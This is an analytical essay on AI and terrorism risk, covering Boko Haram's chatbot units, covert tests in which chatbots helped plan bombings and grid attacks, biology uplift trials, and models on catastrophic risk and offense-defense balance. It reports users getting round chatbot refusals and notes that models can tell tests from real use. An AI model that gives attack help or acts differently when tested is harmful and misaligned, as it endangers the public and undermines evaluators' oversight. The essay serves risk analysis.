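The most detailed account of an armed group using AI concerns Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in north-east Nigeria with two rival factions, one of them allied with Islamic State. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich spoke to former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They told her the group had been using AI for years, as she reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). She conducted 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

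Both factions set up special units to work with AI. Unit members asked commercial systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, for information and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, brought laptops to the camps and taught selected commanders. One session, held between 2023 and 2025, gathered about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The systems sometimes refused to help with weapons or attacks, but the former members said trained users could manage these refusals.

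The interviewees said AI had helped the group make its bombs more powerful, identify captured weapons and review past attacks. One described an attack by 200 fighters in which 60 died, and said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Other attempts went badly. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could clear trenches. Eight fighters made the jump in training, and 18 died.

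These accounts rely on the memories of 27 former members, and nobody could check the size of the explosions. Some interviewees may have exaggerated, or credited AI with things the group learned from experience or from its foreign trainers. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would not otherwise have happened. But the accounts cover both factions and agree about the training and the special units, so the interviewees are unlikely to have invented them.

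The war was also extremely deadly before chatbots were available. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that it had caused about 350,000 deaths by the end of 2020, roughly nine in ten of them from hunger, disease and other indirect causes. Stronger bombs and better tactics could add to the deaths in battle, but most of the dead had lost their food, homes or medical care, and AI would add to those deaths mainly by helping the insurgency survive longer.

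In the Boko Haram case, leaders gained more from AI than cells did. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up to a commander or an AI unit, so the group kept control of the technology and its hierarchy was not flattened. But the factions relied on online services with accounts and subscriptions, and a commander would find it harder to ration a model that runs on a fighter's own phone.

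Islamic State's Afghan branch has used AI mostly for propaganda. It has reportedly run AI courses for its media arm since 2023 and made fake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Subrahmanian, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A group affiliated with al-Qaida has reportedly offered workshops on AI propaganda and a guide to using chatbots for recruitment. Subrahmanian doubts that this will win many new followers, because most propaganda fails and extremist groups often damage their own cause through brutality and infighting.

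### Small plots and willing chatbots

In Europe and North America, most known cases involve individuals or very small groups. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots there that involved generative AI since the start of 2025. In one of the latest, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and alleged that the teenager had used AI in planning it.

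Eleven plots in almost two years is a small number beside the 52 lone attacks that the Institute for Economics and Peace counted in the West in 2024. The true number of AI-assisted plots must be higher, because police do not always find or publish a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. But so many people now use chatbots for so many things that some plotters would use them even if the chatbots made no difference to their plots.

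In the best-known American cases, the attackers died but killed nobody else. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025, a man who had also asked an AI chat program about explosives bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. A bombing in Delhi that November killed more than a dozen people. Subrahmanian reports that the Indian investigators' charge sheet accuses the main suspect of using both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about building a weapon. Nobody can tell from such a case how much the chatbot helped beyond what the suspect could learn from the videos.

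Several organisations have tested whether chatbots will help with terrorism. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four helped them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electricity grid (Meyer 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). GAO called the plans viable in the title of its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. Earlier in the year, the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. According to the German broadcaster DW, 32 per cent of the requests produced information that the testers judged usable.

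These tests show that safeguards on the most popular systems often fail. They don't measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI, because they don't compare its help with what the same person could find in a search engine or a library. A viable plan also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Subrahmanian points out that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, problems that AI can't remove.

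Most of the plans in these cases were for conventional attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should hire experts on conventional attacks and take them as seriously as weapons of mass destruction. That makes sense for preventing the most likely attacks, but weapons of mass destruction matter more for catastrophic conflict, because even a much better conventional bomb would not let a small cell kill anywhere near a million people.

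AI companies can also see some misuse directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include conventional weapons development and biological misuse. Anthropic says that a political activist, several criminals and a state spy each used AI to keep up hacking attacks on many victims, which a year earlier would have needed many skilled people. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

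The company chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is. It also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. Still, the cases show that AI can replace much of a skilled team when the whole job happens on a computer. These hackers stole data and extorted money. To kill many people with the same ability, they would need to control something physical and dangerous.

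### Can AI teach a novice laboratory biology?

Biology is the main worry because a disease can keep spreading after the attack. The best way to find out what AI adds is to compare a group given a chatbot with a group given only the internet. Several teams have done this, using harmless materials or written answers in place of real weapons.

Early chatbots helped very little. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 gave users only a marginal advantage over ordinary searches. For that 2024 study, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and graders scored the accuracy of their answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the biologists' average was 0.88 points higher and the students' 0.25 points higher, but chance could explain both differences. In a study published the same month by the research institute RAND,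 small teams role-played planning a biological attack. Their plans were about equally viable with and without a chatbot.

Newer models have done better at written work. Hiebert notes that the International AI Safety Report found an 80 per cent improvement during 2024 in some models' instructions for releasing lethal substances. In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The groups were small, but the difference was large enough that the company could not rule out a serious risk, and it released the model with stricter protections.

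A larger comparison in early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full potential. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

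Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted physical tasks similar to steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 who had AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a margin of error from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

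So few people finished the series that the trial could only have detected a very large effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, so that ten people with AI finished instead of five, the difference could still have been due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps before they failed. The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in one summer, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots gave no help at all.

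Models have improved a great deal since then. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so by late 2026 a person could probably download a model stronger than those in the trial and use it without any company being able to monitor them. Whether that would help more novices succeed depends on why the first ones failed. A better model that can analyse photographs of their work might help a lot if they misunderstood instructions or did not recognise a mistake, but it would help much less if they lacked steady hands and practice. The computer study suggests that beginners also fail to use much of what a model can offer, and a model that takes the lead could help them use more of it.

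AI systems can also do some biological design themselves. Researchers at Stanford University used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They were experts with a well-equipped laboratory, and they had to build and test the designs to find out which worked. A small group would have to do the same physical work in secret with fewer people.

### Gradual change or a sudden disaster?

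Subrahmanian expects AI's effect on terrorist planning to be "evolutionary rather than transformational". On this view, AI will most likely make low-level attackers modestly more competent. It can organise information and advise on problems, but an advanced operation also takes money, trust, experience and people who can keep a secret. Biological weapons would need laboratories and hands-on skill as well.

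Subrahmanian adds that most terrorists do not want to kill without limit. A disease might kill their own supporters, and they usually want a political result. A government that backs armed groups also has reason to be cautious, because a group with powerful AI might do things its sponsor never intended. Police and intelligence agencies will use AI to examine payments, travel and online messages.

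That last point has limited value because terrorists are rare. Suppose a program checks ten million people, 100 of whom are plotting attacks. If it catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Investigators could not follow all of them closely, and a government that tried would be building the kind of mass surveillance that Subrahmanian also warns about.

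Stephen Casper, Juelich and several colleagues take the possibility of a sudden disaster more seriously. Their October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center is titled *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. Casper and his colleagues examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models and governments could contribute to a major attack using hacking, biology or chemistry. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

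Predictions about how an attack will happen are useful because people can act on them beforehand and check them afterwards. But a decade without an attack would not prove them wrong. Subrahmanian's forecast is easier to test early. If it is right, small attacks should succeed more often over the next few years while the deadliest attacks stay about as deadly as before.

Both views could be right, since the average terrorist might become only slightly more dangerous while one exceptional group does something far worse. Subrahmanian accepts that even a small chance of catastrophe calls for vigilance. The two sides differ more over the main source of protection. Subrahmanian relies mostly on the attackers' own limits, such as their lack of skill and their fear of losing support, while Casper and colleagues concentrate on the decisions of the people who build, distribute and regulate AI. A company's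 mistake will usually do little harm if the attackers' limits remain as strong as they were for Aum, but it could be disastrous if AI weakens them.

Boko Haram used AI to improve the attacks it was already carrying out, which fits the gradual view. But it had special units and foreign trainers earlier than most analysts expected, so terrorists may adopt the technology quickly even if they become deadlier only slowly. According to The Decoder, Juelich also found that some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past.

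Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reports the view that the jihadist movement is now too fractured to mount another operation as sophisticated as the September 2001 attacks. But the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke argue that scattered networks gain the most from tools that make planning easier, though they also warn against alarm. Both points seem right, since planning software can't run a training camp or bring in money and recruits.

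### Knowledge, skill, materials and motive

AI has lowered the knowledge barrier more than any other. A beginner can now get clear answers to questions that once needed an expert, and can keep asking until the answer makes sense. Safeguards slow this down, but the GAO tests and the Boko Haram interviews suggest they do not reliably stop a determined user. Lowering this barrier matters less than it seems to, because terrorists before AI rarely failed for lack of written information. Aum had trained scientists, and Ivins was among the leading specialists in his field.

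Knowledge is also only one of several things an attacker needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people want to commit mass murder with a disease. One in ten could learn what to do, one in 20 could get the materials, and one in 50 could do the laboratory work. If these abilities are unrelated, about one person has all three. If AI teaches all 10,000 what to do, the number rises to about ten. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people with laboratory skill are mostly trained biologists who already have the knowledge, and it would be zero if every skilled person already knew enough.

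AI has lowered the skill barrier much further in hacking than in laboratory work. AI agents can carry out a long computer attack themselves, while the novices in the Active Site trial still had to do all the lab work by hand. Robotic laboratories that accept orders over the internet could change this, since customers would not need bench skills. Operators can screen orders, a check that an attacker working at home would not face, but screening only helps if every operator does it.

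Obtaining materials is the barrier that AI has lowered least. A model can suggest suppliers, but somebody still has to order the goods, pay for them and store them without attracting attention. Many, but not all, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they request. Nuclear weapons remain out of reach because the material for them is still scarce.

The effect on motive is the hardest to judge. Subrahmanian worries most about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death and have no supporters to alienate. The FBI now has a category for people who hate society and want to make it collapse. These people often have few friends and no organisation, and a chatbot could act as a mentor that confirms their grievances and keeps them interested for months. Subrahmanian cautions that most isolated people never become terrorists and that extremist material rarely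 leads to violence by itself.

AI could also help prevent violence. Chatbots could talk some people out of it, and companies could warn the police about worrying conversations, though no company would see the conversations of a person who runs an open model at home.

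## Could one small group cause a catastrophe?

Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and wanted to bring about the end of the world, yet its deadliest attack killed 13 people. That shows how hard mass killing was with the tools of the 1990s. The argument that AI could enable a small group to cause a catastrophe is about tools that do not exist yet, so it rests more on theory than on historical evidence.

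### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because technologies cannot be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

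Bostrom's main example involves Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a bomb needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. He would have had to tell other physicists why they should stay quiet, and others would have discovered the method anyway. A government could have closed physics departments, but former students would have worked out what it was hiding. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

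The argument behind the example runs as follows:

1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make it easy to devastate civilisation.
2. A few people would use such abilities even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Governments cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop every individual or small group.
4. Countries cannot reliably solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
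5. So devastation becomes extremely likely unless policing or global cooperation improves far beyond anything in history.

Steps 2 to 4 describe what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the world as it is, so most of the dispute is about step 1. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

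Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which today would be about 1.2 billion people. The threshold for catastrophic conflict, a million deaths, is more than a thousand times lower. A technology could therefore let small groups cause catastrophes without being a black ball. This means the rival argument to the thesis could be right even if Bostrom's hypothesis is wrong.

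The danger of a weapon depends on both how easy it is to make and how destructive it is, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive, though a group like Aum would become far more dangerous. If five such people could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

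A black ball would not have to empower small groups. His hypothesis also covers technologies that tempt powerful states to cause mass destruction, such as one that would let a country launch a nuclear first strike without facing retaliation.

### Harm from people who mean well

Someone can spread a dangerous ability without wanting a disaster. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all care about the common good and could each take some step alone, such as publishing research on a dangerous virus. Each person estimates, with some random error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, most of them will see this and hold back, but it will still happen if one person is too optimistic, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

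If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person has a chance p of acting, the chance that one person holds back is (1 − p), and the chance that all N people do is (1 − p)^N. If the harm is as large as a typical error in the estimates, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one person acts is then about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

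Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and became the country's most hated pest.

Catastrophic conflict covers only deliberate killing, so an honest mistake does not count as one, but it could give someone else the means to cause one. If ten companies can each release the weights of a model that would help terrorists, the model becomes available even if nine decide against it and only one wrongly judges the release to be safe.

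Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become more reluctant to act alone, for instance by following the majority view among those who could act. In one version of their model, each of four people able to act should do so only if they estimate a net benefit greater than about the size of a typical error. They admit that the historical evidence for their proposal is poor, since much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend acting alone. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

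The historical objection is convincing for most ideas and inventions, because society could usually recover from the bad ones. It is much weaker for a step that could lead to a million deaths. The proposal, though, works only on people who care about the common good, so it could stop a careless scientist or company but not a terrorist.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The same formula works for malice if N is the number of groups with the means to attempt a catastrophe and p is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year. With p at one in 10,000, it gives these results:

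| Groups with the means | Chance of an attempt in one year | Chance of an attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a related model to estimate how long civilisation can survive once biotechnology enables many people to kill on a mass scale. He found a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about human behaviour. His later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), gives simpler examples, including one in which 180,000 people can each create a plague that would end civilisation. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years.

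If the plague cost a billion dollars to make, only 2,755 people and families could pay for it, and the median would rise to 251 years. At 50 billion dollars, about two dozen could pay, and the same formula gives a median of about 29,000 years. The spread of capability matters so much to the rival argument because each fall in the cost of an attack adds many more potential attackers.

But the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption. If it were one in a billion, civilisation's median survival time with those 180,000 people would be about 3,900 years instead of 3.8. When the yearly chance of catastrophe is small, it is close to N times p, so a thousandfold uncertainty in p makes the result nearly as uncertain. The formula shows how risk grows with the number of groups, but it can't establish the size of the risk without a reliable value for p.

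The calculation also assumes that groups act independently, but one attack may inspire others, or the same war or ideology may move many groups at once. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 none of 1,000 groups is willing to act, and that in the remaining year each has a one in 100 chance of acting. Each group's average yearly chance is still one in 10,000, but the chance of any attempt in a given year falls from the 9.5 per cent expected of independent groups to 1 per cent. In the bad year, about ten groups act. Shared causes would concentrate attempts in fewer years, and ten outbreaks at once would be much harder to contain than one.

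The value of p will probably also change as N grows. The first people able to make a dangerous virus are mostly trained biologists with careers to lose, and most have no wish to hurt anyone. If the ability spreads to the general public, p could fall because most people would never think of using it. It could also rise, because people who want to do harm have the most reason to acquire the ability. The police may also break up more groups after an attack alarms the public.

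The formula gives only the chance of an attempt, and most attempts fail. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the chance that 1,000 groups cause a catastrophe in a given year falls from 9.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But AI might raise the number of able groups, their willingness and their success rate together. If each tripled, the risk would rise about 27-fold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, but warns that these factors affect one another because attackers adapt to defences.

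### Who would want to kill millions?

A more basic reply is that almost nobody wants mass death. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) argues that writers on these dangers had studied the weapons and neglected the people who might use them. Torres imagines a world in which everyone has a button that would end humanity. Only someone who wanted everyone to die, themselves included, would press it on purpose. This rules out governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it.

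Some religious groups have had one of these wishes. Aum wanted an apocalyptic war but expected its own members to survive. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 in the belief that a spacecraft would collect them, but they did not try to kill anyone else. Torres found no notable group that had both wishes.

Torres is especially worried about people with private grievances because they are probably the most numerous possible attackers. In the 1999 Columbine High School massacre, two students killed 13 people. They had also planted bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students in it, but the bombs failed to explode. Torres thinks the two students would probably have pressed the button.

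This reasoning is more reassuring about extinction than about catastrophic conflict. A group could set out to kill a million people and expect to survive, as Aum did, or could hate one nation rather than all of humanity. So more people must have a motive for a catastrophic attack than would press Torres's button. Fewer would have a motive to use a contagious disease, because they could not keep it away from their own side.

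Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They find comfort in the fact that an attack on that scale would currently be much harder for one person than for a group. A group needs members who share that aim, and few ideologies lead people to it. Kallenborn and Ackerman name beliefs that the world must perish to make way for a better one, extreme forms of environmentalism, and an ethics that values ending suffering above everything else.

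If one person in ten million (an invented number) had such a wish, there would be about 800 such people in the world. One of them who knew 1,000 people would have only a one in 10,000 chance of knowing another. The internet and cults help such people find one another, but every new recruit might go to the police.

The difficulty of finding people who share a catastrophic aim is a protection, and AI weakens it more than any other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the concern that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts. If AI agents can replace the other members, that person no longer needs to recruit anyone. For now this applies mainly to work on a computer.

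Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded in 2023 that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation in the near to medium term. Most of the evidence on AI agents has appeared since then, and their conclusion does not cover an attack that kills a million people.

A focus on dangerous loners can also distract from larger actors. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, discusses the researcher Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", the actors who would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe. Kemp thinks these are mostly powerful states and companies, since they build the most dangerous technologies. Torres thinks research should cover both loners and these larger actors.

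### When more effort favours defence

Defenders will also have better AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examine what happens when both sides invest more. They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is almost useless because attackers can walk around it, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its value. Extra investment by both sides can therefore help the attacker at first, while there are gaps to exploit, and help the defender later, once the defender can close them all.

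They apply this to flaws in software that the defender does not yet know about. Suppose a program has V flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. If both search at random, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

S = A × (V − D) / V

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
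| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. The defender benefits even more if both sides use similar tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws. Having more resources also helps the defender a great deal. If a small group finds ten of 100 flaws and a large company finds and fixes 90, the group will have only one flaw left to use, on average.

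Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce this pattern: fully protecting any one point stops an attack there, the defender can protect every point, the attacker can find gaps when the defender makes less effort, and the whole attack succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits nine times in ten, about one missile in a salvo of ten gets through, and about 100 in a salvo of 1,000. The attacker therefore does more damage when both sides spend more. It is unclear whether defence against drone swarms would work like this or like a solid wall.

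If police stop 99 per cent of plots, a hundred times as many plots would mean a hundred times as many successes, as with missile defence. A protection that closes off a whole method of attack is like the finished wall, because extra attackers gain nothing. So as capability spreads, society increasingly depends on this second type of defence.

### Hacking

AI has helped small groups most with hacking, which is also where defenders can come closest to a complete defense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. That evidence came largely from security analyses by AI companies, which can see only how people use the companies' own products.

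Defenders have the same tools and often get them first, as with Claude Mythos Preview. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, well over half, and repaired 43 of them. Few defenders can expect to find every flaw, but in some well-maintained programs they may have found more than half.

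The formula assumes that a flaw the defender finds is fixed everywhere, which is often untrue, as the test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. Hospitals, water companies and small firms may run old software for years after a fix exists. Better tools could help attackers against these organisations for a long time, because more people can find or copy an attack while the software stays unpatched.

Even very damaging hacks have killed few people. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that spread automatically from Ukraine to companies around the world. It did an estimated $10 billion in damage, but nobody has linked it to a large number of deaths. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating the equipment by hand.

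To kill a million people, a hacker would probably have to leave a large region without power or clean water for months, which would mean destroying equipment, not just switching it off. This is conceivable, and becomes more so as machines take over work that people can now do by hand. But no hack on record has come close, so hacking currently supports the argument about how often small groups will attack far better than the argument about how many people they can kill.

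### Disease

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biological weapons the only existing weapons that a small group, working alone, might plausibly use to threaten humanity, because a contagious organism copies itself and has no obvious limit to its spread. They also describe natural barriers to extinction, such as the fact that the deadliest diseases tend to spread less easily. But those barriers would do little to prevent a catastrophe of a million deaths. Covid-19 killed only a small share of the people it infected, yet countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths by the end of 2020, its first year.

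Garfinkel and Dafoe leave biological attacks to later research, but their conditions can be applied to these attacks. A filtered building or an immune person blocks an attack at that point, and the defender does not need to protect everybody. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once measures prevent more than two thirds of those infections, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average. Air filters and masks defeat a new virus this way in the city Buterin imagines, where the tenth attacker would do no better than the first.

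Defenses against a new disease take a long time to put in place. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Vaccines also usually protect against one disease, so nobody can stockpile the right one for a virus that does not exist yet. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first people outside trials in Western countries received a vaccine in December, after most of that year's deaths. Air filters work against almost any airborne disease, but most buildings do not have good ones.

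Until there is enough protection to make an outbreak shrink, contagion multiplies the effect of every gap. If attackers and defenders both put in more effort, attackers could therefore keep the advantage for longer in biology than in software, even if defence wins in the end. AI may cut the time it takes to design a vaccine to days, but it cannot do the same for installing air filters in schools.

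So far the main protection has been that few people can do the laboratory work, and the trials with novices suggest that AI had done little to change that by mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards do little to stop someone who runs an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

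### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay that governments should not expect to permanently stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading. She proposed that society prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available.

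In hacking, defenders now have a buffer of about four to seven months, judging by the lag between the best closed and open models. A company that maintains one program can do a lot in that time, but a national health service can't replace thousands of old machines. In biology, even the fastest vaccine programme in history took longer than seven months, so most defences would have to be ready before the buffer began.

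A buffer also helps only if somebody notices that it has started. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so developers might miss a dangerous capability before release. If a company learned of the capability only when users did, closed models would already be spreading it and part of the buffer would be gone. Companies can lengthen the buffer by telling defenders about a capability while the model is still private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

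Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have more time than the lag between models suggests. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and argues that people and institutions take decades to change how they work, however fast the technology improves. They think the best protection against misuse usually lies outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketing request from a fraudulent one, but an email provider can block the fraud when it arrives.

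They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Many such measures, including software updates and disease monitoring, would be worth having even without AI. Resilience also works against attackers nobody has identified, and it does not require guessing p.

The argument that AI will bring change slowly applies less to attackers than to the economy. A hospital needs approval, training and money before it adopts a new tool, but a terrorist needs nobody's approval, and Boko Haram set up its AI units within a few years. If institutions are slow to adopt AI, they will also be slow to use it for defence. Resilience is also better suited to harms that people can recover from. The Federation of American Scientists recommends resilience but says it should not become an excuse for failing to prevent harm at the source.

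Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a terrorist with modest abilities might also sabotage the measures that protect people from other dangers. In Pakistan, one of the last countries where polio still spreads, militants have repeatedly murdered vaccinators and the police who guard them. During a worse epidemic, attacks on laboratories or vaccine deliveries could lead to far more deaths than the attackers could cause directly.

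### Which weapons fit the argument

To cause a catastrophe, one small group would need a weapon that it could obtain and use, and that could kill a million people in a single successful attack. No existing weapon clearly meets both requirements.

Nuclear weapons could come close to killing a million people, but AI does not make plutonium or enriched uranium any easier to get. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 140,000 people by the end of 1945, so a crude device would probably kill fewer than a million unless it exploded in the middle of a very large city. Chemical weapons are easier to make in small amounts, but unlike pathogens they do not multiply, so attackers would need enormous quantities and would face the same problem Aum Shinrikyo had with its sarin factory. Drones can kill people one at a time or in small numbers, so killing a million would take an arsenal that only a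 state or a large company could build, even if AI replaced the operators.

Small groups can already hack computer systems, but hacking has not caused deaths on a catastrophic scale. That could change as cars, power grids and medical equipment come to depend more on software that nobody can override.

An engineered disease is the most plausible way for a small group to cause a catastrophe, because one release could kill millions and the obstacles are mostly skill, materials and the small number of people who want to do it. AI is reducing the skill needed, slowly for laboratory work and quickly for computer work. If the skill needed falls much further before countries have better air filters, disease monitoring and checks on suppliers, the calculation about many groups would become a serious estimate of the danger. The number of people who know how to make a virus would matter much less if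 those defences were in place first.

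## Could many powerful actors keep the peace?

Most people who use organised force want land, money, political office or safety, and their rivals can offer them some of what they want. Peace among many powerful actors would therefore depend largely on whether they could make deals and trust one another to keep them.

### Why a deal should exist

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard theory of why wars happen in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He started from the fact that war destroys things. Two sides that agreed on the likely result would both do better to settle on those terms without fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they don't.

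Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. In a war, A would win all of it with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. A can then expect p − c_A from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. If they agree instead that A gets a share x and B gets the rest, both do better than by fighting as long as

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Because fighting costs something, some split always leaves both sides better off than fighting would. In Fearon's example, two people can divide 100 dollars by agreement, or each pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

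Peace in this model does not require equal strength. If A had a 75 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 55 dollars to A and 5 to B, and both would prefer any split that gave A between 55 and 95 dollars to fighting. Arming the weaker side changes how much each side gets, but does not by itself make war more or less likely.

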